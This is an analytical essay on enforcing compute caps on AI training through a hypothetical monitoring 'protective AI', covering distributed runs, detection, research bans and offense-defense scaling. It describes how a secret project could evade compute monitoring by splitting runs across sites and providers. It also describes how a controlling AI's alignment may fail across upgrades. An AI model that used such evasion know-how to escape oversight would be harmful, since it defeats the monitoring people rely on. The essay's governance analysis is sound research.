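The largest documented run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how anyone with enough hardware could join or leave during training. Participants exchanged changes to the model every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. Software tested whether each contribution improved the model, and a blockchain-based system rewarded the participants. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that there were about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips.

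The table compares the model with two earlier internet runs and two models trained in data centers. The compute figures use the formula C = 6ND. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
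| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data center | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as the data-center models on this test, but Llama 2 beat it on several others. The models learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and Clark describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

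Later projects have spread training in other ways. Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B* describes an early training run for a 100-billion-parameter model on single GPUs around the world. The company says the run reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data center. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* came from a 70-day public competition that ended in August 2026. Contestants repeatedly trained new versions of the best model so far, and a new version replaced it only if it predicted text measurably better. An enforcer counting the compute used to train such a model would have to trace a long chain of contributions from different people.

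Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better than pretraining does, because each one can generate attempts at a task independently. The company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning across more than 800 machines to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model further, producing INTELLECT-2. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the original model. They don't know whether the distributed training caused this.

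All these runs are far smaller than those of the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. But it found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen this decade, because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips.

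Recent growth has been slower than that trend. Training compute rose eightfold between INTELLECT-1 in 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026. At 20-fold a year, it would have risen more than 30-fold.

Under a compute cap, though, projects that train over the internet only have to reach a fixed limit, not a moving frontier. Training Covenant-72B already took about half of the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is about 200 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. Internet projects would reach it in less than two years if their compute grew 20-fold a year, or in about three years if it grew sixfold.

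Whether the growth can last that long depends on how many computers people will contribute. Epoch AI uses two earlier projects as guides. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, 100 days of training would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The machines that run Bitcoin cost around $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

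Neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin closely resembles distributed AI training. Folding@home ran very different calculations, and its volunteers had 4.8 million ordinary processors as well as 280,000 GPUs. Bitcoin pays its participants, so an AI network would need a similar way to make money to attract that much hardware. The Folding@home figure is a better guide to what unpaid volunteers might contribute, and it falls short of a 10^26 cap but far exceeds a 10^24 cap.

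### How long a slow run is worth continuing

A developer with few chips can compensate by training for longer, but beyond a certain length of run it is better to wait for improved chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated that length in *The longest training run*.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting a month later leaves less time for training, but the run will use better chips, better algorithms and perhaps a bigger budget. If a run is two years long, a month's delay costs only 4% of the training time. If progress makes each month of training 9% more productive than it would have been a month earlier, the delay is worthwhile. For a six-month run, the same delay costs 17% of the time, so the developer should start at once. The gain and the loss balance when the length of the run is

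*L = 1 / (gH + gS + gI)*

Here gH is the growth rate of computing power per dollar, gS that of algorithmic efficiency and gI that of spending. Each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If hardware improves 1.37-fold a year, algorithms 3-fold and spending 3.5-fold, then

*L = 1 / (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) = 0.375 years, or 4.5 months*

The same rule applies to a developer who wants to reach a fixed level of effective compute as early as possible. If a run would take longer than L, the developer would finish sooner by waiting to start. The table compares this example with others that use different assumptions.

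| Case | Hardware growth | Algorithm growth | Spending growth | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1.32 | 1.72 | 2.8 | 6.5 months |
| Fast progress | 1.37 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 months |
| Epoch AI's later estimate | 1.35 | 3 | Not counted | 8.6 months |
| Slow progress | 1.2 | 1.5 | None | 1.7 years |

Epoch AI leaves spending out of its later estimate because developers can now add newly bought chips mid-run. It found that the training time of frontier models was growing 1.4-fold a year and would reach the 8.6-month limit around 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a newer hardware growth factor of 1.49, which would shorten the fast case only slightly, from 4.5 months to 4.4.

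Slow progress is the relevant case for a compute cap. If the cap discourages investment and slows research, as its supporters hope, a developer has less reason to wait for better technology and more reason to start a long training run. At 50% utilization with 16-bit numbers, reaching 10^26 FLOP in 4.5 months takes about 17,000 H100s drawing about 12 megawatts. Over 1.7 years, about 3,800 H100s drawing 2.6 megawatts would be enough. The protective AI would therefore have to look for smaller clusters even if it never lowered the cap.

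Tracking new chips strengthens the effect. A secret developer who can't buy more hardware gains nothing by waiting for better chips or a larger budget, so the only growth rate that still affects L, the longest training run worth doing, is gS, the rate at which algorithms improve. If algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, L is about 2.5 years.

A slow training run gives the protective AI more time to find it. A two-year project has more bills, repairs and departing employees than a two-month one, and any of these could reveal it. The protective AI would also have time to investigate weak evidence before it had to act. If the run took only a few weeks, the AI might have to choose between acting on suspicion and acting too late.

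### Cost and detection

Barnett warns that a developer might combine several permitted clusters to train a dangerous model. One proposed answer is to limit the memory of each unmonitored cluster. In DiLoCo, each site holds a full copy of the model, so a memory limit would restrict model size as well as training speed.

The drawback of limiting memory is that people also need it to run models. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored have just enough memory to run the best open models, so a much lower limit would force people to use a monitored site even if they only wanted to run one. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, but a limit high enough to run the largest open models would still leave room to train smaller ones.

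If a memory limit isn't enough, Barnett suggests lowering the number of chips people may keep without monitoring, asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or having intelligence agencies do the searching. He acknowledges that skilled developers might evade the traffic checks and that a lower chip allowance would make monitoring more intrusive. A narrow cap also rules out his proposed restrictions on research into distributed training. Google has ordinary commercial reasons to continue that research, and it publishes much of what it learns.

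Cost protects a high cap better than a low one. At Scher and colleagues' price of roughly $31,000 per H100, the 6,400 chips a developer needs to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year would cost $200 million. If the run were spread across a thousand sites, Epoch AI's estimate of the lost efficiency implies that an equally good model would take nearly four times as much compute. The developer would then need about 25,000 chips, costing almost $800 million before buildings, electricity and staff. Very few besides governments and the richest companies could afford that. The chips for a year-long run of 10^24 FLOP at one site would cost only about $2 million.

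Spreading out a run also makes it harder for an enforcer to detect, because no single site needs an unusual amount of electricity, so power use and heat become poor clues. Ansari notes that programs that recognize AI training become less accurate when a run is divided among cloud providers. He describes a proposal for each provider to count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. Providers would have to share their totals to catch a divided run, and Kryś and colleagues think work on such checks is moving too slowly.

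More sites also leave more clues of other kinds. A thousand sites need a thousand chip deliveries, places to put the chips and people to maintain them, any of whom might talk. But the chips themselves would be easy to overlook, because 25,000 H100s are only about 0.1% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. A registry could account for 99.8% of the world's supply and still miss enough for the training run. The protective AI would do better to combine chip records with evidence about people and money, though this would mean broader surveillance.

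Finding one site might lead the protective AI to the others, because the sites have to exchange data. Closing that site alone would achieve little, since Google designed its newer method to continue when a whole group of chips fails. The protective AI would have to shut down the computer that combines the changes, or most of the sites at about the same time. It would also have to secure the copy of the unfinished model at every site.

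## How much AI research the limit leaves free

In mid-2025, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have ruled out two of the world's known AI models, while a cap of 10^23 would have ruled out more than 300. With the lower cap, the protective AI would therefore have to deal with much of the field rather than a few companies. But even very low caps allow a lot of the research that makes a cap less effective.

### Who is above each line

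Epoch AI lists 33 models released or announced by mid-2025 that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Twelve companies made all of them, and no university is on the list. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33, and the other companies include Meta, xAI, Nvidia, the French start-up Mistral, and China's ByteDance and Huawei.

Only two of these models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch calls the Opus 4 estimate speculative, and Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 series is below 10^26. The next generation may be well above that level. In the discussion that backslashN started, Nesov guessed that a larger Anthropic model, whose pretraining the company has postponed to January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

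Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Different assumptions about investment put the 2027 figure between 10 and 80. McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, which makes the low end of that range more plausible. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. So a fixed cap would block more projects each year, because more companies could afford to exceed it.

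Epoch AI tracks models trained with more than 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, so its data give only a range for the number of models above 10^24 and a minimum for the number above 10^22. By May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, compared with the 11 it had counted in 2020. The costs below are based on Scher and colleagues' figure of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP and the "tens of millions" that *Data on AI Models* gives for 10^25.

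| Cap | Rough cost of a run at the cap | H100s to reach it in a year | Known models above it in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $100 million or more | 6,400 | 2 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Tens of millions of dollars | 640 | 33 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | 64 | Between 33 and about 324 |
| 10^22 FLOP | $10,000 | 1 | More than 324 |

A cap of 10^26 FLOP would not restrict universities, small firms or makers of specialized models, and a cap of 10^25 would restrict almost none of them. Epoch looked for models above 10^25 in biology, audio and game-playing and found none. Image generators take far less compute, with Stable Diffusion 3 using less than 10^23 FLOP. Among video generators, however, Epoch thinks OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, and Meta's Movie Gen took slightly less. Video generators pose little threat to a protective AI, but a cap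 based only on compute would still apply to them.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would also stop Movie Gen and good open models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Few academic groups can spend a million dollars on one training run, so the direct effect on universities would be small. They could be affected more indirectly, because academics do much of their work on models that companies have released, and companies could no longer release new ones of that size.

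A ban on training runs above 10^22 FLOP would affect almost everyone who trains language models from scratch. A single H100 can do that much computation in less than eight months. Even under Scher and colleagues' milder rule for runs of that size, a start-up with a $10,000 project would have to wait for American and Chinese inspectors to read its code.

### What it takes to invent a better method

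Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers use to develop better training methods. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and in the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, he added up the compute for all the models trained in the paper that introduced it and recorded the total speed of the chips used.

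Many of the amounts of compute are tiny by current standards. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including experiments that removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. All of this ran on one machine with eight GPUs, and a single H100 at 50% utilization could repeat it in less than a day. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the Transformer's main calculations, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or two weeks on one H100.

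Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute. Some of these were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check that the results were as good without training a whole model. Testing them could still require many chips at once. For example, the work on ZeRO, which reduces the memory each chip needs during training, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett then calculated that about half of the innovations would have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model that took on the order of 10^21 FLOP. About half would also have been possible with no more than eight H100s, half the number that Scher and colleagues would let people keep without monitoring.

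These limits are much stricter than a narrow compute cap. Barnett considers a limit on all the operations a researcher performs in a given period, whereas a cap on training runs would allow any number of smaller experiments. A cap of 10^26 operations is also tens of thousands of times higher than the GPT-2 level. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

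Barnett's figures leave out some of the compute the research used. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and later researchers may have used far more compute to confirm that a method works in large models. The study also excludes post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers at leading companies had plenty of compute and little reason to use it sparingly. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments and abandon poor ideas sooner. Barnett thinks they might also turn to methods that are most useful for models trained with little compute. This would work against a protective AI, because those methods would help a rival most.

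Barnett found that the compute used to develop new methods grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, and the median amount of hardware used would be about 1,000 H100s. A cap on researchers' total compute at that level might then slow them down. But the trend partly reflects how much hardware researchers had, so it may overstate how much they needed.

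Gundlach and colleagues warned that researchers confined to small experiments may also miss methods that work best at large scale. This matters for a cap of 10^22 or perhaps 10^24, but much less for a cap of 10^26, under which researchers could test a new method on models nearly as large as today's best.

A cap high enough to affect only a few companies therefore doesn't restrict nearly all of the research that lowers the compute a rival needs. In the earlier hypothetical, that compute fell tenfold a year, which brought the rival under a 10^26 cap after one year. An enforcer could restrict some of the research, let it continue in public while monitoring the chips, or keep lowering the cap.

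### Restricting some research

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general AI more capable and research that makes their agreement harder to verify. The second ban could include work on distributed training. They describe these bans as narrowly targeted.

The history of the Transformer shows how hard it would be to restrict only the research that leads to dangerous AI. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced it as a way to translate between languages. To stop it, an official in 2017 would have had to recognize that a translation project on eight chips was a breakthrough for AI in general. FlashAttention would pose a different problem, because it makes training cheaper for medical models and dangerous rivals alike.

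Barnett expects governments to need such restrictions for any restraint longer than a few months. In *The Closing Window*, he classifies continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse and losing track of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse. Inspectors can still find missing chips, but a published method can't be made secret again.

Relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so enforcers could keep track of them through regular interviews, and others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate. Governments might not let foreigners inspect classified programs, and a government with no secret program would have trouble proving that it had none.

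Interviews also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. An enforcer would then have to monitor inference to see what those systems were working on. A protective AI could do this on a huge scale, but it would be reading researchers' work, which the narrow cap was meant to avoid.

A research ban could also hinder AI safety work. Carlsmith points out that restraint is meant to give alignment research more time, so it has to allow that research. But alignment research is hard to separate from the research a ban would target, because people who study how to control capable models often need to train or modify them. A compute cap has the advantage of allowing any safety experiment below the limit without requiring anyone to judge its purpose.

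### Publishing research and watching the chips

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes much greater openness. In this 2026 scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's data centers. Frontier companies would have to publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments immediately. Model weights and some training data would stay inside the data centers. The public could buy computing time there to run their own experiments.

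The group expects that outside scientists could check companies' arguments that their models were safe, and that anyone could search the records for cheating. It also expects that companies would have less reason to pursue a risky method if competitors could copy it at once.

The drawback of open research is that secret projects could copy it too. The group very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to them, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed facilities they could not leave. It prefers openness because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and it expects monitoring to keep most chips from those projects.

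Plan A would restrict some research, though. According to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, American and Chinese regulators would ban "egregiously dangerous research directions". The two governments would also limit how fast companies improved their algorithms, while allowing monitored computing power to grow. The reasoning is that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. This approach is almost the reverse of a narrow compute cap, which limits the use of chips but not algorithms.

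The researcher Tom Davidson criticized Plan A for accumulating "dry tinder", a vast stock of chips that companies could quickly use to make AI more capable if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project has suggested exploring a version that mainly limits compute instead of algorithms, which it thinks would be easier to enforce.

Combining that version with complete openness would be risky if a secret project had many chips. The group's median estimate for a Chinese project was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. At 50% utilization, that many chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than two days. The estimate is for a future in which the world has far more chips than now, but it shows how much a published algorithm might help someone who ignored the cap.

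*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals for American companies that use publication in another way. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute serving customers and 25% on safety research. Auditors would check that the company had published the code and results of that research, so they would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. Having to publish would also give the company little incentive to use that compute to get ahead of its competitors.

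That leaves 5% for everything else, which for a company with a million H100s is enough for nearly eight training runs of 10^26 FLOP a year. The rule would greatly reduce the company's private research but not prevent a large run, whereas a compute cap does the opposite. Lifland and colleagues would therefore also measure what the models can do and change the percentages if progress was too fast.

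### Lowering the cap as methods improve

The other option is to leave research alone and lower the cap whenever better methods require it. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of the innovation study) argued in a 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, that a lasting pause would need ever tighter control. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the cap starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls as fast as algorithms improve, so the margin of safety stays the same.

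| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the cap is 10^25 | Years until the cap is 10^24 | Years until the cap is 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 3.6 | 7.2 | 14 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The cap stays narrow, in the sense of affecting only a dozen or so companies, until it drops below about 10^25 FLOP. That takes about two years if efficiency triples annually, but only seven months at the fastest rate. By the time the cap reaches 10^22 FLOP, the protective AI has to monitor how people use individual H100s.

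Cheaper chips add to the problem. The innovation study estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. If efficiency triples annually, the cap takes 8.4 years to fall to 10^22. By then, a great many people could afford a training run of that size, because it would cost about $1,100 instead of $10,000.

Even slow algorithmic progress would eventually force the cap lower and leave less research free. Goertzel would let his AI Nanny rule for up to 200 years. If algorithms improved by 10% a year, a cap that kept pace would fall from 10^26 to 10^22 in less than a century.

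The main weakness in the argument is that training a dangerous rival may require some minimum amount of compute. If no algorithm could produce one with less than 10^24 FLOP, the cap could stop just below that level, and most university research could continue. Nobody knows whether the minimum is that high, and estimates based on the human brain fall on both sides of 10^24.

The cap might also slow progress by preventing large experiments. The 1.9-fold row uses Forethought's estimate for progress at a fixed, low level of compute. That estimate is probably too hopeful for a cap that starts at 10^26.

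Banning some research would also slow the decline, but the protective AI would then have to monitor more researchers in order to monitor fewer chips. Whether adding a ban is less intrusive than using a cap alone depends on how quickly algorithms would otherwise improve. If efficiency rose only 1.9-fold a year, a cap alone could remain fairly narrow for several years, and a research ban would be hard to justify. If it rose 60-fold a year, the cap would reach universities and start-ups within about a year, so a limited ban might interfere with fewer people.

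### If the cap is temporary

A cap that lasts only six months would not have to fall much. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, it would fall to about 6 × 10^25 if efficiency tripled annually, and to 1.3 × 10^25 if efficiency grew 60-fold annually. In both cases, it would still affect only the largest developers, so there would be little need to restrict research.

Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, and he wants governments to develop the ability to slow AI before they need it. Lifland and colleagues also see a pause as a useful stopgap. Their simplest version would require companies to spend all their compute on running existing models until better rules were ready. A temporary compute cap would still let those companies do small training runs.

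A temporary cap only delays a rival AI, so it makes sense for a protective AI only if the danger will be smaller when the cap ends. Governments might use the time to install verification hardware or strengthen defenses against pandemics and cyberattacks. Researchers might learn how to tell whether a new AI is safe.

The research that a cap leaves free may also make the rival's arrival more sudden. Suppose a 10^26 FLOP cap ends after two years and a company immediately trains a model with 10^27 FLOP. If algorithms had improved threefold a year, matching that model with methods from the start of the cap would have taken 9 × 10^27 FLOP. If they had improved tenfold a year, it would have taken 10^29. The company would gain at once from both the larger run and two years of better methods, which is the overhang that Larsen and colleagues feared from a limit on perplexity.

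Bringing the cap back later would be harder, because researchers would have kept what they learned. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the new cap would have to start at 10^24 FLOP to protect as well as 10^26 FLOP did two years earlier. It would immediately apply to start-ups and universities that the original cap had never affected.

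## Whether a lead over rivals can make up for a weakening limit

The best defense of a narrow cap is that it only has to keep rivals weaker than the protective AI. Models trained at the cap will become more capable as algorithms improve, but the protective AI can use the same algorithms. The cap can therefore stay where it is if a rival is dangerous only when it can beat the protective AI. But if models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, however strong their opponents are, the cap eventually fails.

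### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper and more efficient training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a developer who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, earlier described both effects for methods that learn from less data.

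Pilz and colleagues give an example in which the developer with the largest budget is the first to train a model with some new ability. A mid-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can do it too, but by then the first developer's models are far better. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders stay ahead unless performance reaches a ceiling. Those developers could use their stronger models for defense, such as by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

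Under a compute cap, the protective AI would be the biggest spender, and nobody else could legally catch up by spending more.

### A hundredfold lead

The lead can be expressed as a ratio of effective compute:

*lead = (protective AI's training compute × its algorithmic efficiency) ÷ (rival's training compute × its algorithmic efficiency)*

Suppose the protective AI is exempt from the cap and trains with 10^28 FLOP, while rivals stop at 10^26. If both use the same algorithms, the protective AI has 100 times as much effective compute as a rival, however efficient those algorithms are. The table shows effective compute, in FLOP at first-year efficiency, if efficiency triples every year.

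| Year | Rival's effective compute | Lead if the protective AI retrains each year | Lead if it never retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 100 | 33 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 2.43 × 10^28 | 100 | 0.4 |

If efficiency triples annually, rivals' effective compute grows 243-fold in five years. A protective AI still has its 100-fold lead at that point if it has used another 10^28 FLOP to retrain with the latest methods, but it has fallen behind if it hasn't changed. Rivals overtake the unchanged AI after 4.2 years at this rate, after two years if efficiency grows tenfold annually, and after just over one year if it grows 60-fold annually.

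A protective AI that keeps retraining can also use these periods as warning time. With threefold growth, it reaches each level of ability about four years before its rivals can, so it could study what models at that level can do and prepare for rivals to have them. Few developers have that much time today. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year.

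A cap on training doesn't guarantee the protective AI a lead in inference. A company could legally train a model at the cap and run it on more chips than the protective AI has, so the protective AI might be the better model but have fewer copies running.

### Diminishing returns

A hundredfold lead in compute is a much smaller lead in ability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the advantage of big spenders will shrink because each additional FLOP improves a model less than the one before. They use this formula for a language model's loss:

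*loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7*

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. At the start of the example, the rival's loss is 1.80 and the protective AI's is 1.75, a difference of 0.051 before rounding. If efficiency triples every year and the lead stays 100-fold, the difference falls to 0.022 after five years and 0.009 after ten.

Gundlach and colleagues analyze a scenario that favors the leader more, in which the leader's spending grows about 3.6-fold a year while the other developer always spends $1,000. Even so, under their formula the gap starts to shrink after a little over three years, or about ten with an older scaling law. In their data on actual models, the cheap-to-run ones were catching up with the best, but a comparison of small and large models was inconclusive.

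In a later paper with Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, Fogelson and Brown found that the conclusion depends on how one measures ability. The gap must eventually close if the measure has a maximum, as an exam score does, but it can last forever if there is no maximum.

The loss formula shows how both can be true. However much the algorithms improve, a hundredfold lead roughly halves the avoidable loss (the part above 1.7). Suppose this also halves the error rate, from one step in 100 for the rival to one in 200 for the protective AI. If a single mistake ruins a task, the rival has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and the protective AI has an even chance of completing 138. Once better algorithms have cut both error rates tenfold, the difference per step is tiny, but the protective AI can still complete tasks twice as long.

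That is a modest gain from 100 times the compute. But the formula describes pretraining, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning.

Fogelson and colleagues also make an exception for contests, where each side looks for situations the other handles badly and a slight advantage can decide the result. In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program is no more useful against people, but it still has an advantage over the phone. In a common model of such games, a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the two players' combined strength. If strength is proportional to effective compute, a player with a hundredfold lead in compute wins 99% of the time, however much both improve. If strength grows only with the square root of compute, that player wins 91% of the time.

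This supports the idea of relative danger, since a rival that has to defeat the protective AI is in a contest with it. But a 99% chance of winning each contest may not be enough. If the results are independent, the protective AI will more likely than not lose at least one of the first 70, and it may not survive a loss.

### Harms that need only a fixed level of ability

Some rivals never have to compete with the protective AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. With so many people able to do it, some would destroy cities, whatever the penalty. In another of his examples, five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a biological agent that kills billions. He thinks civilization would then probably last only a few years unless governments became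 far better at stopping such people.

Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists. He concludes that if one does, and no protection against it is possible, the world will remain permanently vulnerable. In that case, even a more intelligent defender could not invent a defense.

Biology is the most worrying real case. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model might not find cures for toxic agents designed by a somewhat weaker one. They also point out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. A dangerous specialized model might therefore fit under any of the proposed caps from the start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, add that a pathogen multiplies on its own while people are still developing a treatment, and that many viruses still have no cure.

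The protective AI could still use its lead to stop an attack before it began. It could, for example, control laboratory equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA, as Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments do. This works if the attacker needs something that few suppliers sell. If the materials are widely available, the protective AI has to watch people instead. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI reviews the recordings for suspicious activity. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. Such surveillance might prevent the attack, but the narrow cap was supposed to make it unnecessary.

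### How attack and defense scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models covers software flaws that attackers can exploit because the defender hasn't found them. If a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the expected number the attacker can use is

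*A × (N − D) ÷ N*

The table applies this to a system with 1,000 flaws. The last column assumes the defender finds 100 times as many flaws as the attacker.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Usable flaws if the attacker finds 1/100 as many |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 900 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Greater investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later, once few flaws are left to find. A large lead helps at every stage before that. The model assumes that each side finds flaws at random and that nobody introduces new ones. A hundredfold lead in effective compute also might not let the protective AI find 100 times as many flaws.

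Even a protective AI that knew about every flaw in a power grid might be unable to protect it, because finding a flaw is useful only if someone fixes it. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that power grids, water systems and other infrastructure can run for years or even decades without fixes. Sometimes the operator can't interrupt the service, or the company that wrote the software no longer exists.

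In other cases, such as missile defense, a constant lead gives less and less protection as both sides grow. Suppose a warship fires ten interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. About one missile in 1,000 gets through. An attack with 1,000 missiles therefore scores about one hit, but an attack with 100,000 scores about 98, even though the defender still has ten times as many weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path.

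Attacks with pathogens were left to future research. The existing results give no general reason to expect that a lead sufficient today will still be sufficient when both sides are thousands of times more capable.

The writer Tabarrok takes a more optimistic view, arguing that new technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defense. The argument relies partly on a graph in which the rate of deaths in conflict shows no long-term trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* finds this somewhat reassuring but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. Past wars are also weak evidence about a weapon that a few people could use to kill billions.

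### Secret algorithms

The hundredfold lead holds only if both sides have equally good algorithms. If a rival secretly discovers a method that is 100 times as efficient, the lead disappears. If the method is 1,000 times as efficient, the rival is ten times ahead without breaking the cap.

Secrecy can also help the protective AI, which can read everything researchers publish while keeping its own discoveries to itself, as leading companies increasingly do. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. If the protective AI's methods improved fourfold a year and everyone else's threefold, a 100-fold lead would grow to about 420-fold in five years.

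The protective AI can't calculate its lead without knowing what its rivals have discovered. Unless it monitored researchers, it would need a lead large enough to keep it ahead even if a rival had made a major discovery it didn't know about, and nobody knows how large that is.

### Upgrades and alignment

A protective AI that relies on its lead has to keep improving, and each upgrade could change its goals. Suppose it retrains whenever its lead falls from 100 to 10. The table shows how often it would retrain and, assuming a 1% risk per upgrade, the chance that at least one upgrade in ten years would leave it misaligned. The 1% is only illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure.

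| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time between upgrades | Upgrades in ten years | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | About 5 | 5% |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10 | 10% |
| 60-fold | 7 months | About 18 | 17% |

Goertzel would allow his AI Nanny 200 years. If it were upgraded once a year, with about a 1% risk of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure over that period would be 87%.

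Hendrycks and colleagues warn that controlling AI systems as they design their successors is a continual process. Safeguards that work on one generation may fail on the next, and repeatedly testing the later stages would risk disaster. They think loss of control is likely if AI systems do this research by themselves at full speed. Careful testing between upgrades should make the process safer, but rivals would be catching up in the meantime.

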